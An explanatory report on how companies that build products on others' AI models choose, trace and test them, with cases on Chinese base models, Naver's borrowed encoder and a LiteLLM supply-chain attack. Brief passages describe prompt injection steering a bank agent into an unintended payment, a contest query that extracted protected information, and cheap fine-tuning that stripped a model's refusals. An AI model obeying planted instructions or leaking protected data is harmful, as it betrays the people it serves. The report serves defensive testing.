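# Safety practices at AI integrators outside the frontier labs

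## What an AI integrator is and what it builds

An AI integrator is a company that builds AI systems for customers, or runs them at scale in its own business, mostly using models that other companies made. Most organisations that use AI get it through such a company. These systems range from software that sorts incoming email to assistants that look up records, draft letters and change entries in a database.

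Integrators turn frontier developers' models into finished products for customers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models, and lawmakers usually identify these companies by the amount of computation used in training. For example, a hospital might buy an assistant that answers nurses' questions about its treatment guidelines. A developer trained the language model. The integrator chose that model, connected it to the hospital's documents, wrote its instructions and sold the assistant to the hospital. The hospital decides who may use the assistant and for what, but has little say over how it works internally.

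Researchers make similar distinctions under other names. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) separates "foundational AI firms", the few producers of large models, from "AI implementors", which use or adapt those models for particular applications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes upstream from downstream developers. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another party's model through further training or "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it do more than produce text. This group is wider than integrators because it includes hobbyists as well as multinationals, but it excludes organisations that use a model without modifying it.

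"Mid-tier" is a working label, with no legal definition, for the larger integrators, companies with many AI products and no frontier model of their own. In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, included a definition of "integrator" in a draft contract clause for language models. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary of the June draft by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four roles: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that selects, configures and adapts it for a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished application. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that GSA removed all four definitions from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October, and instead passed duties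 down to subcontractors according to the work they do, such as design, deployment or monitoring.

Sorting companies by the work they do suits those that do several jobs at once, because a company can publish a model under its own name and still be an integrator for much of its work. The South Korean search company Naver trains its own models, but The Asia Business Daily reported that the government found one of them insufficiently independent because it used parts of a Chinese model. The Japanese internet group Rakuten (2025) announced a model of about 700 billion parameters for use across its own services. An earlier and much smaller Rakuten model started from one by the French company Mistral, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page *rakutenai-7b-instruct*. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reported that South Korean developers had built nearly half of their 2026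 models on Chinese technology, most of it Alibaba's.

### The parts of a product

A typical product has six parts, and the integrator makes or chooses nearly all of them.

- The base model is the general-purpose model at the bottom. What it learned in training sits in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.
- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance a few thousand past support questions with good answers. It shifts the weights so that the model's outputs come to resemble the examples. Many products skip it.
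- Instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, are text that the integrator's software places in front of every request. They set the task, the tone and the limits.
- Company data are the customer's own documents and records. The software usually searches them for each request and hands the relevant passages to the model, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
- Tools are other programs that the model can call on, such as a calendar, a payment system or a database.
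- The user interface is what people see, perhaps a chat window or a button inside software they already use.

Integrators often add filters, or "guardrails", that check the model's inputs and outputs. The GSA draft listed guardrails, system prompts and retrieval sources as the ways an integrator adapts a model.

When a nurse asks the hospital assistant about a child's dose, the software searches the hospital's guidelines, picks a few passages and combines them with the instructions and the question in one text. The model uses that text to write a reply, a filter checks the reply, and the interface displays it. If the dose is wrong, the model may have misread a correct passage, the search may have returned the page for adults, or the hospital may have left last year's guideline in the folder the software searches. Testing only the base model would not reveal the last two faults.

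How much of its base model an integrator can inspect and change depends on how it gets the model. It can rent access through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which its software sends text to a model on someone else's computers and gets text back. The model's owner keeps the weights and can update or retire the model. Alternatively, the integrator can download an open-weight model. According to Foster, the licences for such models often allow a company to run the model commercially, host it where it likes, connect it to other services and fine-tune it. Some licences add conditions, such as a ceiling on the number of users, and few developers release their full training data. GSA's final clause defines an "open-weight model" as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not. An integrator with the weights on its own servers can thus change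 a model thoroughly without knowing what code and data were used to train it.

### Narrow systems and agents

A narrow system does one task. For example, a bank might use software that reads each incoming message and assigns it to one of twelve departments. The possible outputs are known in advance, so the bank can compare a few thousand of the software's assignments with those of experienced staff and count the errors. Some narrow systems use a large language model, and others use a small model trained for the task.

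An agent takes several steps toward a goal and uses tools on the way. Given a complaint about a double charge, a bank's agent might open the customer's account, find the two payments, check them against the refund rules, send the money back and write to the customer. Each step depends on what the agent found in earlier ones, so nobody can list all its possible courses of action beforehand. The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Because the agent acts on what it reads, hidden instructions in a complaint could also lead it to make a payment that no one at the bank intended.

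Narrow systems can still do harm. One that only scores loan applications can lead a lender to turn thousands of people down unfairly, and the EU AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk for that reason. A narrow system mostly does damage when people rely on a wrong output, whereas an agent can do damage directly, through the tools and permissions that the integrator gave it.

### What safety governance asks of frontier developers

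Much AI safety governance was written for frontier developers, who are expected to do roughly five things. The developer publishes a safety policy that names the severe risks it watches for and what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published one. It tests new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. It publishes the results, usually in a model card or a longer system card. It reports serious incidents to a public authority, and it lets outside evaluators examine its models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends measures similar to most of these: risk limits set in advance, adversarial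 testing, public system cards and independent audits. The EU AI Act makes some of these practices mandatory for providers of general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk, who must evaluate those models and report serious incidents. Integrators receive little attention. Barrett and colleagues write mainly for developers of large models, expect companies that build on those models to need only some of the guidance, and exclude small stand-alone narrow systems.

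### An invented integrator

The test case is an invented company with 900 staff and annual revenue of $300 million. It runs 40 narrow systems and six agents. It fine-tunes and hosts one open-weight model and rents another through an API, but it has never trained a general-purpose model from scratch. Its customers include a bank, a European hospital group and a US federal agency.

Under GSA's June draft, the invented company would have held at least three of the four roles. It would have been an integrator because it adapts models, a service provider because it delivers finished applications to the agency, and the operator of the model it hosts. It is debatable whether fine-tuning would also have made it a developer.

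The company has a different testing gap with each of its two models. When it fine-tunes the open-weight model, it creates a version that the original developer never tested, and nobody else will test that version unless the company arranges it. The rented model has been tested by its developer, but if the developer updates it, the company's earlier checks apply to a version that its customers no longer use.

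### Where safety is settled

How much safety work the invented company ought to do depends on a disagreement about where AI becomes safe or unsafe.

According to one view, safety depends mostly on the model maker. A refusal trained into a base model carries over, at least initially, into every product that integrators build on it, so one fix by the maker can reach thousands of companies. The makers are also few and rich, and Williams and colleagues call it sensible for regulators to start with them because they have the resources to reduce risks effectively. Makers also know more about the model because they have its training data and early versions, and Barrett and colleagues describe them as "uniquely positioned" to foresee what it could do once someone gives it tools. The argument is strongest for the gravest harms. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, careful work at a company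 that uses the model to route phone calls won't prevent that.

Integrators have a commercial reason to agree, since they do not have to repeat safety work the model maker has done. They also have a practical reason, because a company that rents a model cannot inspect its weights.

The opposing view is that much of safety depends on the deployed system. The same base model can draft advertisements in one product and move money in another, and the model's maker may not know the payment limits, how good the customer's records are, or how the staff overseeing it were trained. Older safety-critical industries reached a similar conclusion. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system in operation, because many accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed. US bank supervisors took a similar position in 2011, when they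 told banks to validate the models they bought from vendors as well as the ones they built.

Integrators can also weaken a model's safety training. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning did this, sometimes unintentionally, and add that upstream developers are unlikely to foresee every modification. They expect that rules will have to make upstream developers guard against risky modifications, and they would add direct duties only for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. However, their concern is with modified models, and the hospital's outdated guideline would cause harm even if nobody changed the model's weights.

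The two views conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters often have different harms in mind. Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has the information and the ability to act, or has substantially more of either than others in the chain. Under that rule, the invented company has little responsibility for preventing biological weapons misuse when it rents a model, but nearly all the responsibility for limiting the refunds its agent may pay. Responsibility for fine-tuning is harder to assign, because the company makes the change and is the only one that can test the result, but it may not know as much as the model's maker about what the original training instilled and how easily fine-tuning can undo it.

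## How integrators choose a base model and how its origin is checked

An integrator's choice of base model determines much of what it can later inspect, test and repair. The integrator usually starts with what the job requires: which languages people will write in, how quickly replies must arrive, whether the model has to use tools, and whether the customer's data may leave the country. It then tries several models on examples of the real work and compares the price, licence and country of origin of those that perform well enough. Public rankings help it decide which models to try, but a model that leads in mathematics may be mediocre at sorting hospital letters.

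### Renting or downloading

An integrator can rent a closed model from its developer, run an open-weight model on its own servers, or pay a hosting company to run one.

| | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the integrator's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Open to inspection | Open to inspection |
| Who handles prompts and data | The developer or its cloud partner | The hosting company | The integrator |
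| Fine-tuning | Only where the developer offers it | Usually possible, with the host's tools | Any method the integrator can afford |
| Updates and retirement | The developer decides | The host decides, but the integrator can move the weights elsewhere | The integrator decides |
| Watching for misuse | The developer does some of it | Depends on the host | The integrator does all of it |
| Training data | Usually secret | Usually secret | Usually secret |

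In all three arrangements, the integrator writes the instructions, connects the company data and adds its own filters. Downloading the model gives the integrator the most control but also the most work. A developer that rents out its model may notice the same fraud attempt across many customers and block the accounts. Nobody monitors a downloaded model for such misuse unless the integrator does.

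Cost depends mainly on volume. Developers charge for API access by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, while a server costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Suppose the invented company can rent a model for $2 per million tokens, or host a similar one for $15,000 a month in hardware and engineers' time. Hosting becomes cheaper above 7.5 billion tokens a month. At 500 tokens per email, that is 15 million emails, so a small product rarely justifies its own server. Companies also tend to underestimate the cost of hosting, because they easily forget to count the monitoring and security updates it requires.

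Language affects both quality and price. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, and one designed mainly for English cuts other languages into smaller pieces. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver's technical report on a Korean open-weight model, compares the model's tokenizer with one that OpenAI published in 2022. On general Korean text, OpenAI's tokenizer averaged 1.56 characters per token and Naver's averaged 2.15. A Korean document of 10,000 characters would therefore take about 6,400 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer and 4,650 with Naver's, a saving of 27% if the price per token is the same. By the same calculation, English text would take about 6% more tokens with Naver's tokenizer.

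The licence determines what the integrator may do with the weights. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences, allow commercial use and modification as long as copies keep certain notices. Some developers write their own terms. Naver's licence for this model, for example, allows commercial use under specified conditions. Terms can become stricter from one version to the next. A company that has downloaded a model can normally keep using it under the old licence, particularly if that licence is irrevocable, as Apache 2.0 is, but it may have to accept new terms to get the next version.

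A model's country of origin raises several concerns, some easier for an integrator to address than others. An integrator that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not send its customers' data to the developer. But self-hosting does not change what the model learned in training, and it does not help if a customer forbids models from a certain country.

### The House report on Chinese models

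American politicians have pressed the question of origin hardest. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, they compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The carriers that bought that equipment, mostly small and rural, did so because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argued that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

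The committees used three companies as examples. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), all three supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

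DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tried out models from six or more Chinese developers. It had put 25 Chinese model families into use, spending $5,000 or more on computing and operation for each. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. These answers only partly support the comparison with Huawei. The difficulty of replacing a model seems to depend on how deeply a company has built it into a product, and an integrator can make the switch easier by testing a substitute before it needs one.

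The third company was Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had built its own-brand model on a Chinese one.

The report attributed adoption to price, ease of customisation and performance close to the frontier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found only one American open-weight model in the top ten of the latest independent ranking they reviewed, in tenth place behind six Chinese models. They also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading website for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's software may fetch the same file hundreds of times while another fetches it once and serves millions of people. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, comes closer to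 measuring actual use. It reports that the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for renting models, were all Chinese. But developers who use a marketplace to compare models may be unusually sensitive to price. Neither figure measures what share of American companies' AI runs on Chinese models, and the committees conceded that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending records would not show their use either.

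On security, the committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They made a stronger argument about the models' behaviour, citing independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An integrator that tested such a model only on ordinary programming tasks would miss the fault. The committees also cited an assessment that someone had cut the refusal rate of a new model by the Chinese developer Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That risk applies to any open-weight model, including American ones.

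The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, a story for the news site The Record, lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for recording where models come from;
- create an AI "bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product;
- bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
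- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems and allow a narrow waiver. In its first 20 or so pages, the report does not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

None of the companies immediately answered The Record's request for comment, but Airbnb told Reuters in a statement that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". It described its Chinese models as limited in number, open-source and run only through approved US-based providers. Reuters also reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether this was gaining support. John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, welcomed the idea.

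Thomson Reuters, the parent company of Reuters, told the news agency that it also uses Qwen, runs it on its own infrastructure, and has substantially retrained it for safety, accuracy and neutrality. A disclosure rule that required only the country of origin would not distinguish that model from an unmodified download. Customers would learn more if the company also had to state what it had changed and how it had tested the result.

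### Products that did not name their base

Anysphere's customers had no such information when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. The company presented the model as its own and said it performed as well as leading American systems at a lower price. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The House committees found that the base model became public because an independent developer identified it. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Anysphere, then acknowledged that leaving Kimi out of the launch announcement had been a mistake.

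Anysphere appears to have had permission to use Kimi. Moonshot said publicly that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial arrangement. The version it used, Kimi K2.5, came with a modified MIT licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A licence like this can contractually require a few successful companies to disclose their base model, but it doesn't require smaller ones to do so.

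When Cognition, which owns the rival coding tool Windsurf, launched the coding model SWE-1.5 in October 2025, it said that it had further trained a leading open-source base model, but did not name it. Developers guessed that it was one of Zhipu's GLM models. Customers could tell from the announcement that another company had done the original training, but without the name they could not look up that company's safety tests.

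In March 2026, Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a model of about 700 billion parameters, for download under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its announcement credited the open-source community in general terms. Because Rakuten had published the model's files, developers could open the configuration file, which tells other software how to load the weights, and within hours they found the name of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. Customers can only rent Composer 2, so outsiders relied on a stray identifier in the product's network traffic to learn its base model.

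All three companies may have added a lot of value through their own training, and open licences are meant to let companies build on a model. The omission matters because a fault in the base model may also be present in the product. When a researcher reports a weakness in Kimi, a bank that uses Composer 2 can act on the report only if it knows that Composer 2 is built on Kimi.

### South Korea's test of independence

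A South Korean company lost its place in a government programme over part of a model. The science ministry had selected five teams in August 2025 to build national AI models, so that the country would not depend on foreign companies that might raise prices or withdraw licences. Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI led the teams, which received government-funded computing chips. The ministry planned to cut the number of teams in stages to two by the end of 2026.

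The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* describes the ministry's two requirements. A team had to design its model and pre-train it from scratch in South Korea, so a fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The model also had to be free of licensing problems with other companies' models.

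Scoring was separate from that rule. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, an expert review for 35 and a user assessment for 25. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 experienced AI users tried websites built on the models. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. Only NC AI would have been eliminated on points alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026).

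Naver's model contained a vision encoder, the component that converts images and video into numbers a language model can process. After the teams presented their models on 30 December, developers compared the encoder's weights with those of Alibaba's Qwen and found them almost the same. Newsspace (2026) reported a cosine similarity of 99.51%.

Naver confirmed it had used Qwen's encoder and called this a deliberate engineering decision. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve that carries signals to the brain, and argued that the rule should cover the brain, meaning the part that generates answers, and not components that need no retraining. Naver added that it had its own vision technology, VUClip. In The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, the company said it could switch to an in-house encoder later. Critics quoted in the same article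 replied that a vision encoder also picks out what matters in an image, which they considered part of the brain's work. Unnamed industry sources said the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters.

On 15 January 2026 the ministry removed Naver Cloud from the project. In Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a translated transcript of the briefing, second vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that using outside encoders was common, but that Naver had used the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. Ryu thought a national model had to start from newly initialised weights, so that a team could not rely on someone else's training. Naver had told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one played a small part, but the ministry disregarded this explanation because it arrived too late.

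Experts disagreed about whether the rule made sense. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, told Digital Today that a model meant for essential national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence, and that the decision was predictable. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued that legal rights matter more than who trained the model, and that nobody needs to build a model from scratch if South Korea can modify and run it on its own. The second argument fits the project's stated purpose better, because a foreign company cannot raise the price of weights that Naver already holds under an irrevocable licence. But the country would lack the experience of training an encoder, which the ministry also wanted teams to have.

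The ministry's case was weakest on timing, because only eight days before the decision an official had told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. After the decision, the ministry promised clearer criteria for the next round, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself. Naver accepted its removal and did not reapply. In June, Naver announced its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

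### What cosine similarity shows

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To compare two models, an analyst writes out the matching weights of each in the same order, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products. The analyst then divides by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

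The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when one list is a copy of the other or a positive multiple of it.

An encoder with only three weights, (1, 2, 2), can serve as an example. Someone copies it and trains it a little further, which shifts the weights to (1.1, 1.9, 2.1). The products of the matching weights add up to 1.1 + 3.8 + 4.2 = 9.1. The two sets of weights, treated as vectors, have lengths of 3 and about 3.04, so their cosine similarity is 9.1 / (3 × 3.04), or roughly 0.998. Another encoder, with the weights (2, −2, 1), has a similarity of 0 to the original because the products add up to 2 − 4 + 2 = 0.

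Encoders have many millions of weights, and two teams that train separately start from different random numbers, so the similarity between their main weights is normally near zero. A similarity of 99.51% is therefore very hard to explain without copying, and Naver did not deny that it had copied.

The figure also bears on whether Naver had left the encoder frozen. An exact copy would score 100%. If the two lists of weights, treated as vectors, have the same length, a score of 99.51% means that they differ by about 10% of that length, so someone had apparently trained the encoder further. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* likewise says that the encoder stayed "unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean signs, landmarks and text. Both the score and the paper conflict with what the ministry told reporters.

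There are at least two ways to reconcile the accounts. Ryu spoke of video and audio encoders, and may have meant a different Naver model that also processes sound. Or the developers may have compared Naver's encoder with a slightly different release of Qwen, since press reports name both Qwen 2.4 and Qwen 2.5. Either way, further training would not have satisfied a rule that required teams to start from new weights.

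A dispute over Upstage, a start-up in the same project, shows how the measure can mislead. Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another Korean AI company, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale signals inside a model to keep training stable. Developers usually set these parameters to 1 at the start, and they often stay positive and fairly close together, so they can have a high cosine similarity even in unrelated models.

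For example, if one model has the LayerNorm values (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and an unrelated model has (1.1, 0.9, 1.0), their cosine similarity is 2.99 / 3.02, or 0.99, because all the numbers are near 1. The Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average before making the same calculation. The lists become (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0), and the result is −0.5, which means one list tends to be low where the other is high. Naver's encoder, by contrast, scored high on both measures, with a reported Pearson correlation of about 99%.

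Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation at a public session on 2 January, comparing Ko's method to accusing one English dictionary of copying another because both use the same alphabet. The company showed its training logs, copies of the model saved at different stages, and curves in which the error began high and fell gradually, as it does when training starts from random weights. It also reported that its Pearson analysis found no shared pattern. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, agreed that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism. Ko's side apologised, and Upstage advanced to the second round, although some evaluators criticised how it had credited open-source work.

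Cosine similarity can also fail to detect distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model may pick up the stronger model's abilities, mistakes and phrasing, yet its weights can start from random numbers and end up very different from the original's. US security agencies have accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Comparing weights would neither confirm nor refute the charge, so investigators need other evidence, such as account records at the company whose model was copied.

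One model can also influence another through the choice of training data. Naver's team fine-tuned a small Qwen model, made by Alibaba, to score Korean documents for quality, and used the scores to filter out poor ones. This use of Qwen left no weights in the finished model. Naver disclosed it in its technical report, and an outsider probably would not have found it by examining the model.

Most integrators could not run the comparison. It requires the weights of both models, so it does not work on a model rented through an API. It also does not work on two models of different shapes, because their weights do not match up. A company that wants to know where its rented model came from has to ask the supplier, and preferably write the answer into the contract.

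### Documents that come with a downloaded model

A downloaded model usually comes with a model card and a licence, and sometimes a use policy. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that records a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A useful card also lists the base model, the languages covered, the training data's end date and the developer's safety tests. Some developers put much of this in a longer technical report. Naver's report gives the share of code, mathematics and general text in each stage of pre-training, and names the Qwen encoder.

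The developer writes the model card and decides what to leave out. An integrator can rerun the published benchmarks, but without the training text it cannot verify Naver's statement that rewriting cut the personal information remaining in that text from 89.28% to 0.13%. The card also describes the model as the developer tested it. If the developer placed a separate filter in front of the model during safety tests, a company that downloads only the weights does not get the protection that the results suggest. Fine-tuning changes the model and can weaken its safeguards, so the card no longer describes the model once the integrator has fine-tuned it.

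A use policy lists what people may not do with the model. Meta's Llama licences include one that forbids uses such as weapons development, but the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences do not. The developer has little means of enforcing a use policy, because it cannot see what a company does with weights on its own servers. The policy still has some practical value for the integrator, because the integrator could lose the right to use the model if it breaches the policy, and it can pass the same prohibitions on to its customers.

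Each of these documents covers one model, but a product may contain several, along with data and ordinary software. The AI bill of materials that the House committees want would list them together. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its G7 partners published guidance on what such a list should contain at minimum. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the guidance extends the "ingredients list" already used for software to models, datasets, performance indicators and AI-specific infrastructure. It is meant to reveal risks, including those related to model provenance.

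For its hosted model, the invented company could record the following:

- the name and exact version of the base model, and where the company downloaded it;
- a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight;
- any earlier models that the developer says it used, including for distillation or filtering data;
- the licence and use policy as they stood on the day of the download;
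- the data, date and test results of the company's own fine-tuning.

The hash proves that the company is running the file it downloaded, but not that the developer described the file's history honestly, so the company has to trust the developer for the entry on earlier models. The company can still use the list to answer its federal customer's questions about origin in an afternoon, and to identify which products to examine when someone finds a fault in the base model.

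### Software between the model and the product

The same list needs to include the ordinary software around the model, as an attack in March 2026 showed. LiteLLM, an open-source library maintained by the company BerriAI, lets a program call models from many suppliers in the same way. Integrators like it because they can change models without rewriting their product. It also handles API keys, the secret codes that identify a company to each supplier and determine which account is billed.

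On 24 March attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. BerriAI warned in its security notice that these versions contained code that stole passwords and keys from the computers where people installed them. It believed the attackers had got in through a compromised security scanner that it used when preparing releases. PyPI blocked the altered versions within hours. According to BerriAI, customers who ran its official packaged version were not affected, because that package specified exact versions of its components and did not fetch the altered ones.

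No check on the base model would have caught this. An integrator could have picked a well-documented model with a clean history and still lost its keys to that model and any cloud passwords stored on the same machine. Fixing the version of each component and waiting a few days before accepting a new one would have kept the altered releases out, but a company that always waits will also get urgent security patches late. Giving each product its own key with a spending limit would have reduced the damage.

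Speed matters most once such an attack becomes public. The invented company has 46 AI systems, and some may contain LiteLLM only because another library installed it. With an up-to-date list of components, its engineers can find the affected systems the same morning and replace their keys, rather than having to search all 46 while the stolen keys still work.

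## How integrators test their systems

Integrators test a product by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs with what a good product would produce. For ordinary software, programmers can usually specify the correct output in advance. A product built on a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and it may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Testers therefore have to define failure before they can measure how often the product fails.

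### What an integrator can test before release

Most useful tests look only at behaviour, so an integrator can run them on a rented model as easily as on one it hosts.

| Test | What the tester does | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Runs real cases with known answers and counts the errors | Not needed |
| Harmful or false output | Asks for things the product should refuse, and asks questions its documents cannot answer | Not needed |
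| Bias | Changes only a name, sex or age and compares the results | Not needed |
| Data leaks | Plants an invented customer record and tries to extract it from another account | Not needed |
| Hostile input | Tries to talk the product out of its instructions, or hides new instructions in a document it will read | Not needed |
| Repeat after an update | Runs all of the above again on the new version | Not needed |
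| Internal signals | Measures whether the model's internal states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones | Needed |
| Resistance to retraining | Fine-tunes a copy to see how easily its safeguards come off | Needed, unless the developer offers fine-tuning |

Even accuracy depends on how testers measure it. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore non-profit, covers tests on 17 products and gives the example of "faithfulness", a common score for summaries. Some versions of the score check that the source supports every statement, while others check only that the source contradicts none. A summary that says a patient does not smoke, when the doctor's report never mentions smoking, fails the stricter check but passes the looser one. An average score can also hide a critical error, since a summary of a colonoscopy report may get nearly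 everything right and still be useless because it gives the wrong number of polyps.

A product that refuses everything would pass tests for harmful output, so integrators also need to test for unnecessary refusals. Changi Airport in Singapore therefore measured its visitor chatbot's false refusal rate, the share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered.

To test for bias, the recruitment company MIND Interview had a tester calculate impact ratios for its candidate-screening tool. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio does not show why the rates differ, so a tester would also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

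Simple questions can make AI applications leak protected information. In a 2026 contest run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), participants tried to extract such information, and one query that IMDA (2026) lists was "Do you know any special words?" IMDA suspects that in some languages the models did not recognise "special words" and "secret phrase" as names for what they were supposed to protect. An integrator that tests only in English would not find this weakness.

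After a model update, the integrator needs to compare results test by test, because the total can stay the same while the failures change. Suppose an integrator's assistant for a bank passes 285 of 300 tests both before and after the developer updates the model. The update might have fixed 12 of the old failures and introduced 12 others, including one in which the assistant reveals another customer's balance.

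Testers can use fixed rules to grade answers such as dates and amounts. Expert staff are the most reliable graders of free text, but they are slow and expensive, so many testers use another language model instead. The grading model can share the faults of the product it grades, especially if both use the same base model. A sensible precaution is to have experts grade a sample as well and check how often they disagree with the grading model.

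No standard defines how many failures are too many. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) suggests listing the failures that are unacceptable however rare they are, and retesting until none remain. For other failures, it suggests comparing the product with its previous version, similar products or people doing the same job.

### Why the base model's results are not enough

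A developer's published results, usually in the model card, do not cover the rest of the product, where faults such as the hospital's outdated guideline arise. The same kind of fault can also take a different form inside a product. In the Singapore institute's example, a general-purpose model might make up a historical event, while a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy that the company then has to honour or disown.

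Testing the steps inside a product can show where a fault comes from, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that reads medical reports and recommends how often a patient should return for check-ups. Its testing partner, SoftServe, first compared the final recommendations with an expert's. It then also checked the facts the model had extracted from the reports, and ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the engineers know which step to repair. Ordinary code can grade these last two checks, so they don't need a language model.

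The developer's test results still help an integrator rule out models. A base model that often invents facts when given a document will probably do so inside a product too. Good results are weaker evidence of how the product will behave, especially if the integrator then fine-tunes the model.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Their examples were ordinary instructions with helpful answers. *SafeTune* (2026), a paper on software for repairing the damage, reports that other researchers have since reproduced the effect in several families of open-weight models.

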